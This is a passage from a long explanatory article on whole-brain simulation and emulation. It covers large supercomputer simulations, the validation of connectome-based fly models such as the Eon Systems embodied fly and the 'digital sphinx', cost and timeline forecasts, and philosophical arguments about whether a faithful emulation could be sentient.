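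Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 quadrillion operations per second for this simulation. If this speed and the 32 seconds describe the same run, each neuron needed about 26 million operations per millisecond, about 20,000 times Izhikevich's figure for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. This much detail may be worth the extra computation in studies of how a seizure spreads or how a faulty ion channel affects a circuit. The published run shows the cortex at rest, without senses, a body or a task. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called the simulation a technical feat but "only the first step".

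### What the Jülich group ran, and what it projected

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated at most 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian machine Leonardo. A network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the numbers for the human cortex, is a projection for JUPITER, the new supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the Jülich team showed a network of this size running on JUPITER, but the team's paper describes no such run.

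Their main contribution is a faster way to build a network across many GPUs. Before a simulation can start, every connection has to exist in the right memory, and each GPU has to know where to send its spikes. The method works as follows:

1. Each GPU creates its own neurons, 225,000 of them in the Leonardo test.
2. For each of these neurons, it draws 11,250 senders at random from the whole network and stores the connections in its own memory.
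3. If a sender belongs to another GPU, the receiving GPU gives it a local stand-in, which is only an index number, and attaches the connections to that.
4. During the simulation, a spike from the sender reaches the receiving GPU as one short message. The GPU looks up the stand-in and delivers the spike along the stored connections.

The GPUs can do the first three steps without exchanging messages. In networks where each GPU sends spikes directly to particular others, the sending GPU needs a list of which of its neurons have stand-ins elsewhere. It produces the same list as the receiving GPU by running the same random number generator from the same seed. In the Leonardo test, the GPUs instead broadcast their spikes to one another, and each checked a table for stand-ins.

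These connections are stored individually in memory, whereas CerebroSim regenerates its synapses. Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan model doesn't store individual synapses either. Storing them takes far more memory, but it could allow a simulation to load a measured connectome or change its connections through learning.

The computing centre's rules limited the team to 256 of Leonardo's nodes. To estimate what a bigger machine could do, they had four GPUs build their share of a much larger network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This measures memory use and set-up time without simulating the network's activity. On this basis, all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion connections, and Golosio and colleagues expect JUPITER, with nearly twice as many nodes, to reach the scale of human cortex.

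That projection is plausible for memory, but it does not show how fast such a network would run, because the time spent exchanging spikes grows with the number of GPUs and the dry run leaves that time out. The Leonardo network was also smaller than the one on the K computer 11 years earlier, with an eighth of the neurons and a quarter of the synapses. The progress is in density, with each GPU holding about 19 times as many synapses as a K computer node.

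The test network leaves out almost all of a brain's structure. It has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and any neuron can connect to any other. This unrestricted connectivity makes it a demanding test of communication, because most connections in a real brain are short and only some neurons send axons to distant areas.

The same paper includes a smaller network with much more biological detail. It represents 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, each by a patch of one square millimetre. The links between areas come from experiments that traced axons in monkeys. The new method built this network in 56 seconds instead of 686. Simulating one second of activity still took about 15 seconds on 32 GPUs.

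### Do mammalian brains need neuromorphic hardware?

Felix Wang and James Aimone of Sandia argued in 2024 that realistic simulations of mammalian brains will need neuromorphic hardware. Wang and colleagues repeat the argument in their paper on the fly brain, noting that even a simplified human brain needs one of the world's largest computers to run. More realistic neurons and synapses, or more complex behavior, would exceed the capacity of any current supercomputer. The record simulations were possible because they used regular or statistically uniform wiring, which suits conventional machines. Real brains are wired unevenly, and neuromorphic machines should handle that better than GPUs.

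The evidence supports the claim about realism. The human cortex has about 1,800 times as many neurons as the Fugaku model. If the computation grew in proportion, simulating a human cortex at that level of detail in real time would take more than 50,000 Fugakus. CerebroSim ran at 1% of peak performance, which also fits the claim that ordinary processors are poorly suited to this work.

Neuromorphic machines would not necessarily do better, because they also have a memory problem. Loihi 2 keeps all its synapses in small, fast memories on the chip, which take up a lot of silicon per byte. At the density of the fly simulation, storing the 230 billion contacts of a mouse brain would take about 160 Hala Points. Merging contacts and better packing would each reduce that number, but the 1,024 GPUs in the Leonardo test already held 11 times as many synapses as a mouse has. Zanichelli and colleagues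 describe a general shift from CPU supercomputers to GPUs, though CPUs can still set records, as CerebroSim did.

GPU clusters are therefore well ahead on storage. Which kind of machine is faster remains unknown, because no one has run a mammal-sized network with wiring as uneven as a real brain's on either. Golosio and colleagues leave users to balance the load across GPUs, and they list loading a complete connectome from a file as future work. If a mouse connectome slowed a GPU cluster severely, the Sandia argument would be much stronger. Neuromorphic designs that keep their synapses in larger external memories, as SpiNNaker does, might also avoid the storage problem, with some loss of speed.

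### Why build a network the size of a brain?

Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, said in JARA's *Ready for Exascale* that his group's software had been able since 2014 to simulate about one percent of the human brain's neurons with all their connections. He wants to go further because "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", a remark Tangermann quotes from *New Scientist*.

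A good technical argument supports this. The cortical circuit that many machines have run needs artificial input in place of what the rest of the brain would send, and a larger model can generate more of this input itself. The macaque model settles into different patterns of activity depending on the strength of the synapses between areas, and one of these patterns resembles the resting activity of a lightly anaesthetized monkey. An isolated patch can't show this effect because it has no links between areas.

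But that result needed 4 million neurons and data on how 32 areas connect. It supports linking areas realistically more than it supports simulating 20 billion randomly wired neurons.

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who develops software for simulating brains on GPUs, told *New Scientist* that even if researchers can build simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". Researchers can make a network larger by buying more memory and processors, but to model a particular brain, or even a typical human one, they need data on wiring and cell properties that nobody has measured. Diesmann's claim could still be true, since a large random network might reveal something about large networks in general, but only data from brains can show whether a brain does the same thing.

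### When, and for how much?

Jun Igarashi, who worked on both the K computer and Fugaku simulations, published a projection in 2025 based on trends in supercomputers, connectomics and neural recording. He expects simulating a whole mouse brain at the level of cells to become feasible around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain later.

Schons gives estimates for emulation, a higher standard. He thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and a human one could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both estimates depend on someone first emulating a brain of fewer than a million neurons. The Allen Institute published similar dates in May 2026. It estimated three to eight years for the fruit fly and larval zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human, and says a human emulation would occupy an entire data centre.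 Eon Systems, a start-up, also plans to emulate a mouse.

These forecasts agree partly because they share authors. The Allen Institute's dates come from an article about the report that Schons led, and Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote that report, also worked on the Fugaku model. All the forecasters work in the field, and some would benefit from funding that a nearer date might attract. This makes their agreement less reassuring, though it is no reason to dismiss their estimates.

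The costs are easier to check than the dates. A billion dollars for a mouse brain is about $14 per neuron, which has to cover the map, the recordings and the model. In recent work on larval zebrafish, the map alone costs about $100 per neuron, so Schons's figure depends heavily on better tracing software such as PATHFINDER. For a human brain, $30 billion would be about 35 cents per neuron, nearly 300 times less than the zebrafish figure.

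## Testing the model against the animal, with and without a body

Running a brain model is easier than finding out whether it works like the brain. The table lists five kinds of test that researchers use, starting with the weakest. A model can pass a weak test and still fail a stronger one.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output as another simulator | The machine computes the equations correctly | Whether the equations fit the animal | Fly model on Loihi 2 |
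| Same activity as recorded neurons | The model can reproduce what the neurons did | Whether it does so for the same reasons | ZAPBench, described below |
| Correct response to stimulating or silencing a cell | The cell has roughly the right influence | Cells and conditions that nobody tested | Fly feeding experiments |
| Correct behavior in a simulated body | The loop from senses to movement can work | Which part of the loop did the work | Eon Systems' fly, described below |
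| Learning as the animal does | Experience changes the model in the right way | Other kinds of memory | Odour learning in the fly model |

This order assumes that the brain model itself produces the result. If separate software generates the walking, a simulated fly that walks is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about one silenced neuron, even though it looks more impressive.

### Why different models can produce the same activity

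Take neurons A, B and C from the four-neuron circuit described at the start, and suppose that A and B always spike together. C has a threshold of 7 mV, and a researcher who records all three neurons sees C spike every time. Many pairs of weights would explain this, including any pair that adds up to 9 mV. Silencing A or B narrows the choice:

| Weight, A to C | Weight, B to C | Both active | A silenced | B silenced |
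|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mV | 5 mV | C spikes | No spike | No spike |
| 1 mV | 8 mV | C spikes | C spikes | No spike |
| 9 mV | 0 mV | C spikes | No spike | C spikes |

Some doubt remains even then, because weights of 3 and 6 mV would give the same results as 4 and 5.

A fly neuron has about 100 connections on average. To work out the weights of k connections from recordings, a researcher needs at least k input patterns, none of which is a combination of the others. An animal behaving naturally may never produce that many, because groups of neurons tend to be active together. Zanichelli and colleagues write that passive recordings alone are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. They want researchers to stimulate chosen cells with light and measure the "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others.

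The Berkeley group's feeding experiments were a test of this stronger kind, and the fly model did well. But the result depended partly on how strongly Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's neurons. The model gave one false alarm among 106 neuron types when they stimulated each type at 50 spikes per second, and five more at 200.

### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for the second test in the table, built from a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. A program receives either 4 or 256 time steps of activity, each about a second long, and must predict the next 32.

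The first entrants were general forecasting networks, similar to those used for weather or electricity demand. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) reports that a network working directly on the microscope's three-dimensional video predicted activity better than methods that first reduce the video to one trace per neuron. None of these programs contains the fish's wiring, so even one with a perfect score would be a simulation of the fish's brain activity, not an emulation.

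The Harvard, Janelia and Google teams also imaged this same fish's brain with an electron microscope, so the benchmark should become more useful for brain modelling once the fish's connectome is ready. Researchers could then give one program the real wiring and another a shuffled version. If only the real wiring improved the forecast, that would be good evidence that the connectome contains information about activity that the recordings don't.

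The recordings track calcium, which rises and falls more slowly than a neuron's voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues say that calcium imaging typically takes 1 to 30 samples per second, too few to capture individual spikes. A model could therefore match the recordings closely and still get the timing of its spikes wrong.

The Berkeley fly model would do badly on a test like ZAPBench. None of its neurons fires without input, so it would forecast no neural activity in a resting fly.

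### Scoring the fly model as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales, each with four levels, the lowest of which is "pure simulation". They call a model that meets their minimum a "minimal brain emulation". If the levels run from 0 to 3, the Berkeley model scores roughly as follows.

| Scale | Berkeley fly model | Score | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Whole-brain connectome, with contacts counted by software | 2–3 | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
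| Neurons included | 127,400, or 91% of the current brain map | 2 | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | Excitatory and inhibitory only | 1 | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | 0 | Connections that change, grow and disappear |
| Neuron detail | LIF neurons | 2 | Neurons with several compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | 0 | Several interacting systems with feedback |
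| Time resolution | Fine enough for spikes | 2 | Microseconds or faster |

The fly model's zeros for plasticity and neuromodulation are enough to rule it out as a minimal emulation. Adding learning at one site, as Asis did for odours, would raise the plasticity score but leave neuromodulation at zero. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, is one of the report's five authors, so these standards do not come from a hostile critic.

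The scales measure what a model contains, and nobody yet knows which components matter most. A model with detailed neurons and badly chosen parameters could score higher than the Berkeley model but predict less. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want tests of what a model does, including how it behaves in a body and how it responds to controlled disturbances.

### Judging a model by what its body does

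In 2023 Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test". In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person in a written conversation. An artificial animal would pass the embodied version if it dealt with its surroundings as skilfully as the living animal does. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam.

Zador and colleagues intended the test as a goal for AI research. Its advantage as a test of a brain model is that an animal's skills are varied and flexible, so a program that had only memorized one movement would fail. Its weakness is that it measures only behavior. A robot beaver run by a conventional computer could pass, and we would learn nothing from it about how beavers' brains work.

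### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly controlled by a simulated fly brain. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. The video came with the claim that Eon had put a copy of a brain in control of a body. The website Human Progress reposted the claim as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*.

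A few days later the company explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is the Berkeley model. The body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly and which has 87 joints. It moves in MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces and contacts. The parts work together in a loop:

1. Virtual food or dust touches the body, and the program activates taste or touch neurons in the brain model.
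2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as turning or speeding up.
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements of the joints for 15 ms, and the fly's new position changes what it senses.

Most of the output neurons that Eon reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly. Another, oDN1, sets its forward speed, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. For feeding, Eon reads MN9, the motor neuron from the Berkeley group's sugar experiments.

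The controllers in step 4 produce much of the movement a viewer notices. They had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model doesn't have to compute where each leg goes. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little the brain model contributes to the movement. In a real fly, much of the "engine" is in the nerve cord, which the model lacks.

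Eon also chose by hand how strongly each sensation would drive the sensory neurons and how far a given firing rate would turn the body. The simulated fly has eyes, and the program feeds the output of Turaga's model of the visual system into the brain, but Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company had also tried escape and backward walking, but neither appears in the video, and the body could not yet perform an escape.

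A real brain controls its body through many more channels. Bates, Phelps and colleagues report about 1,300 descending neurons in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, their June 2026 map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They also found that sensory neurons in one part of the body most strongly influence the motor neurons in the same part. Wilson, a member of the team, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* that "most actions are probably driven by these local loops". If she is right, a model of the brain alone leaves out the immediate cause of most of a fly's actions.

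### Was it an upload?

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, whose visual model Eon used, says that any random network connected to the body in the same way might produce a walking fly. He adds that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one.

He is probably right about the walking, because NeuroMechFly's controller will make the fly walk for any network that sends it a speed signal. His objection applies less to the moments when the fly stops to groom or eat. By Eon's account, no trained component sits between the sugar-sensing neurons and MN9, and the Berkeley group found that MN9 almost never responded when they shuffled the model's weights. The fly's wiring therefore seems to determine when the fly eats, even if it doesn't control the legs. But the Berkeley group tested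 the model without a body, and Eon doesn't report shuffling the weights in its own demonstration.

Outsiders could not easily check Eon's work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon released code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the new part, the connection between brain and body. According to the blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, one hobbyist was annoyed enough to rebuild some of the system from the company's description, which took about three days.

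"Upload" is the wrong word for this model. Its wiring came from one particular fly, but the demonstration doesn't test whether the model kept anything that fly had learned. The model also can't learn anything new, and it has no hunger, hormones or changes of mood. "Emulation" doesn't fit either, by the standards of the report that Shiu co-wrote. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model", the second of which describes it well.

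Eon is much more careful in its technical explanation than in its publicity. It lists most of the limits above and warns against treating the simulated fly as proof that wiring alone can produce the animal's full range of behavior. It presents the system as a platform for research and demonstration, and suggests using it to predict the functions of little-known descending neurons based on when they become active. Experimenters could then check those predictions in living flies.

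### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd model in reply. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk. *eLife* published the paper with three peer reviews in August 2026. The model is one of the few embodied fly models from that year to have been peer reviewed.

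The fly body has 148 sensors that measure the angles and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues mixed the sensors' signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether those neurons normally respond to touch, chemicals or something else. The activity then spread through a model of all 302 of the worm's neurons. An artificial neural network, called the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs.

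Only the decoder learned, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself towards those that score well. Here, actions scored well when they made the legs move like those of filmed flies. The model walked realistically, though its nervous system had fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

A decoder can do this because it needs only activity that varies enough to work with. In the simplest case, the decoder's output y at each moment t is a weighted sum of the activity h of n neurons:

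y(t) = w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + wₙhₙ(t).

Matching a target movement at T moments gives T equations with n unknown weights. If n is at least T and the neurons' activity is varied enough, a perfect solution always exists, whatever the wiring. Walking is even easier to match because it repeats. In the sphinx, signals from the moving legs made the activity of the worm's neurons rise and fall in time with the steps, and the decoder only had to turn that rhythm into the next step.

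A trained input layer can cause the same problem. If it computes the right response before passing anything to the connectome, the connectome only has to relay that response.

Brunton and colleagues conclude that the worm's wiring contributed nothing specific, and that a randomly connected network would have done as well. They are probably right, but they didn't run that comparison, which the first reviewer asked for. Two reviewers also doubted that the model was as meaningless as the paper claims. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. One of these reviewers suspected that the worm's wiring would do worse at a task such as navigating by sight.

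The same reviewer asked how the team could have known the model was worthless if it had not been absurd from the start. The walk might have looked identical with a fly connectome in the middle. Benjamin Cowley, who builds models of fly vision, told The Transmitter that a practical test would be to check whether a randomly connected connectome can do the same thing.

### Shuffling the wiring

The researcher first trains the complete system with the real connectome and records its performance. As a control, a program then reassigns the connections at random, ideally keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections the same, and the researcher repeats the training from the beginning. If the shuffled system performs equally well, the trained parts account for the performance. If it performs worse, the difference measures how much the real wiring contributed.

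In 2019, before anyone had a complete fly connectome, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* compared a model of 20,089 fly neurons at rest with a shuffled version. The Berkeley group's later test with shuffled weights was similar, but not entirely fair, because the team had chosen the model's one free parameter to suit the real wiring. A stricter test would choose the parameter again for each shuffled network.

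The most informative example with a body is *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tsinghua University that uses the FlyWire connectome to control a simulated fly that walks, turns and flies. A trained input layer compresses 1,253 measurements of the body and its surroundings into a short code and sends the same code to every sensory neuron, so light-sensing cells receive information about leg joints. A trained output layer turns the activity of the connectome's output neurons into 59 commands to the body. The neurons don't spike, and each has its own trained values.

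All the networks first learned by copying an existing controller and then improved by trial and error. The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome with its weights | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Connectome, all weights equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled, same fan-in and fan-out, weights equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
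| Completely random, weights equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the first row, but the second is the fairer comparison because the shuffled network had no weights. In that row, the real wiring reduced the error by 19 to 37%. Making the connectome's weights equal removed about half of its lead over the shuffled network on the sharp turn. The weights are also biological data, so the obvious next step would be to shuffle the connections but keep their weights.

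The wiring therefore helped, but the shuffled network could still walk, with an error only a few degrees larger. The trained values in each neuron also mattered. When the team removed them and made the weights equal, the real connectome's error on the sharp turn rose to 13.2 degrees, almost the same as the error of the shuffled network that kept its trained values.

The model also walked well despite at least one doubtful biological assumption. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, the choice that had spoiled the Berkeley model's response to bitter tastes. Training could apparently compensate for the error, which is useful in a robot controller but a drawback in a model meant to show how a fly's brain works.

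### Flies that play video games

Programmers began connecting the male fly's connectome, MaleCNS, to games within days of its publication in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. The first to attract wide attention was Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, who put a simulated fly into the block-building game Minecraft. Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) explains that events in the game stimulate the model, and the resulting activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. People involved in these projects said they were combining real wiring with rules of their own and had not uploaded a fly.

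Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected the same map to the shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), his program sends each frame's brightness to 3,335 light-sensing neurons and its colours to another 811, then converts activity elsewhere in the network into turning, moving and shooting. Because a fly has no neurons for firing a gun, Wormuth had to choose which activity would trigger a shot.

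Wormuth's project is more ambitious than most because it tries to make the simulated fly learn. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), he wrote that the program stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101 when the player's character is hurt in DOOM. According to the gaming site PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto one output neuron of the mushroom body, the fly's main centre for learned associations. Real flies learn to avoid a smell that came with a shock in a similar way.

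So far it hasn't worked. PlayGround.ru reports that an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning and that the character still didn't survive after thousands of rounds. In a New York Times article that Business Standard republished as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), Wormuth says that the fly has killed an enemy, but that he doesn't think it has learned to do so in order to win. The fly may be failing because the mushroom body deals mainly with smells, whereas Doom supplies only pictures. Asis had better results with a similar circuit when he gave it odours.

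The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of cutting blocks in time to music, looked far more skilful. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, quotes the developer as saying that the fly was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. It therefore made little use of what it saw. The weighted sum used above to explain the digital sphinx suggests how this can happen. A three-minute song at 60 frames per second has 10,800 moments to match, and MaleCNS has about 166,700 neurons. A decoder that read enough of those neurons could in principle memorize the whole performance.

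Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about the overlap between brain research and AI, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. He concludes that most of them don't show a complete path from sensation to movement. Some train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and others adjust the connectome's connections until the output is right. He writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point". Getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop is still a research problem.

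Several of these projects have published their code, so anyone could rerun them with the wiring shuffled. A simulated fly brain with shuffled wiring would probably learn the Beat Saber track just as well. The Doom simulation does not yet play well enough for a useful comparison.

Fly researchers have been friendlier to the games than to Eon's announcement, perhaps because the programmers claimed less. Mark Unthank, who taught a fly to parallel park after hundreds of failed attempts, said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do". Nelson Spruston, the executive director of Janelia, told The New York Times that he had never imagined such uses and found them exciting and fun. He also thinks they demonstrate "the power of open science", since outsiders could start using the map within days of its publication. Arie Matsliah of Princeton gives some of the credit to AI coding tools,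 which can now build a simulation from a few prompts.

Sebastian Seung told The Transmitter that the recent papers on connectome simulations mark the start of "an entirely new field". Most models published by then had predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained, so it was still unclear how much such models could help researchers discover. Brunton and colleagues are optimistic too, provided that modellers connect the right neurons to the right muscles and sensors and test their predictions in living flies. MaleCNS makes it easier to connect the right neurons because it includes the nerve cord and the motor neurons for the legs and wings. A future model could send its signals to simulated muscles instead of to a controller that can already produce walking.

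## Could a faithful emulation be sentient? The main arguments

Suppose engineers build an emulation that passes every test in the previous section, though no existing model comes close. Those tests measure activity and behavior, and people who agree about both can still disagree about whether the emulation feels anything.

Most of the arguments are about consciousness, which covers any experience, such as seeing red. Sentience is narrower, because it requires experiences that feel good or bad. The difference matters little for a faithful emulation, which would include whatever circuits make an animal's experiences pleasant or unpleasant.

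### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that a system has a mind because of how its parts interact, whatever the parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this idea precise in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He describes a system's functional organization by listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. In the four-neuron circuit described at the start, the components are A, B, C and D. Their states are their voltages and any spikes still in transit, and the weights and delays set the rules.

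Chalmers argues that if one system is conscious, any other system with the same organization has the same kind of experience. The organization has to be described in enough detail to fix how the system would behave in any situation, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. His condition is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of an emulation. If he is right, a faithful emulation is as conscious as the brain it copies, so an emulated fly would have experiences only if real flies do.

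One objection is that some systems with the right organization seem absurd candidates for sentience. Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, imagined the population of China acting as neurons and signalling to one another in a brain's pattern. Many people can't believe that the crowd would have an experience of its own. Chalmers replies that 100 billion neurons do have one, even though it is just as hard to see why they should.

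### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers tries to break this tie with two thought experiments in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips. The first is about "fading qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

1. Assume that Robot, a silicon system with the same functional organization as you, has no experience.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. They continue until your brain is like Robot's. Your behavior never changes, because your organization never does.
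3. You had experiences at the start and have none at the end, so they either vanish at one replacement or fade gradually.
4. If they vanish suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with such a jump in it.
5. If they fade, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink at a basketball game but sincerely describes bright red uniforms. Joe complains of a throbbing headache and feels only a twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
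6. Chalmers finds Joe very implausible and concludes that Robot is conscious after all.

This argument doesn't exclude the possibility that Robot sees blue where you see red. The second thought experiment, "dancing qualia", is meant to do that. It divides the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one stage must change the experience enough for a person to notice. Surgeons install the chips for that stage beside your own neurons, with a switch between the two. Each time they flip the switch, your experience changes. But the chips send the rest of your brain the same signals as the neurons did, so you don't notice or say anything. Chalmers thinks it even less plausible that someone could miss such a change while paying full attention. He adds that the molecules in our neurons change all the time while their function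 stays the same. If the material mattered, our experiences might already be changing like this without our noticing.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, accepted that experience might fade but denied that the patient would be mistaken about it. He imagined the patient realizing he is going blind and trying to say so, but hearing his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could correspond to this new thought, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and Searle did not think the chips could think. This is a strong reply to anyone who believes that thoughts depend on what happens in the brain.

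The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) denies in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that the patient would notice a change. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the back of the brain sends exactly the same signals to the front whichever way the switch is set. The argument about Joe has a similar problem, because it is aimed at people who don't trust what Robot says about its experiences, and they have no obvious reason to trust Joe either. These objections seem to me the most damaging, because the thought experiment guarantees that the patient will report no change, whatever happens to the experience. Chalmers has shown that his opponents must accept serious errors of introspection, but not that such errors are impossible.

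In the talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes no sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip that replaces a cell might respond a millisecond late, or two parallel processes might be slightly less synchronized. These differences accumulate as surgeons replace more cells, so the patient's experience might change too.

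Chalmers has replied that brains are noisy, so a copy need only produce a result that the original could have produced. This resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard for emulation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change each time they operate, so a copy that matches one operation may diverge from the original over many. This is a good reason to doubt claims of perfect copying, but he concedes that it doesn't show that the lost details matter to experience. To show that, he needs a separate argument about biology.

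Both thought experiments depend on a person who can describe and judge his own experience, so neither applies directly to a fly. Their conclusion could still extend to flies, because it would be odd if organization determined experience in humans and something else determined it in insects.

### Searle on simulation and duplication

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce a mind. His main subject was intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, but he applied the same reasoning to pain.

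Searle considered the reply that a program would understand Chinese if it reproduced the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the same firing pattern in a system of water pipes, where each connection between pipes stands for a synapse. A man who knows no Chinese opens and closes valves according to instructions, and the system produces correct answers in Chinese. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the firing pattern but lack the brain's causal powers, by which he meant whatever physical properties allow a brain to produce a mind.

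Searle thought that expecting a computer model of pain to hurt was the same mistake as expecting a model of a rainstorm to make people wet.

The usual reply to Searle's water-pipe argument is that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. On the weather comparison, Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness* accepts that a simulation is not the thing it simulates but denies that this settles the question. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds numbers, and an emulated Atari console really lets people play its games. Searle assumed that experience is like wetness, which depends on water, while functionalists assume that it is like addition, which depends only on a pattern of steps. The rainstorm comparison doesn't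 establish which assumption is right.

Searle allowed that a machine other than a brain could have a mind if it had the right causal powers, but he never identified those powers, so his argument offers no way to test whether a particular chip has them. If someone described them in terms that applied to both neurons and silicon, the result might look a lot like a functional description.

### Integrated information theory

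Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more specific reason to deny that a computer running an emulation is conscious. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed it, sets it out with Christof Koch in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014). They start from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified, and work out what a physical system would need to have such experiences. The main requirement is that the system as a whole must have effects on itself that its parts wouldn't have separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this.

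To calculate Φ, a theorist first works out what the system's present state implies about its possible past and future states. The theorist then divides the system at its weakest point and measures how much of that information is lost. If two units copy each other's state, blocking the influence in either direction makes a difference, so the pair is integrated. If the first unit drives the second but receives nothing back, blocking the second's influence on the first changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any network in which signals only travel forward, however complicated.

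According to IIT, when several overlapping groups of parts are integrated, only the most integrated group is conscious, so a small physical change can have a sudden effect. Tononi and Koch predict that if surgeons gradually weakened the fibres between a person's two hemispheres, one experience would abruptly become two. A supporter of IIT can therefore reject Chalmers's claim that consciousness would not vanish at a single replacement.

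The evidence for IIT comes mainly from studies of people. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of someone who is awake, the response is complex and widespread. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. IIT also explains why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex, seems to contribute little to consciousness, since it consists of small modules that work mostly independently. But a functionalist could also expect consciousness to depend on widespread interaction in the brain, so these results are not evidence about whether computers can be conscious.

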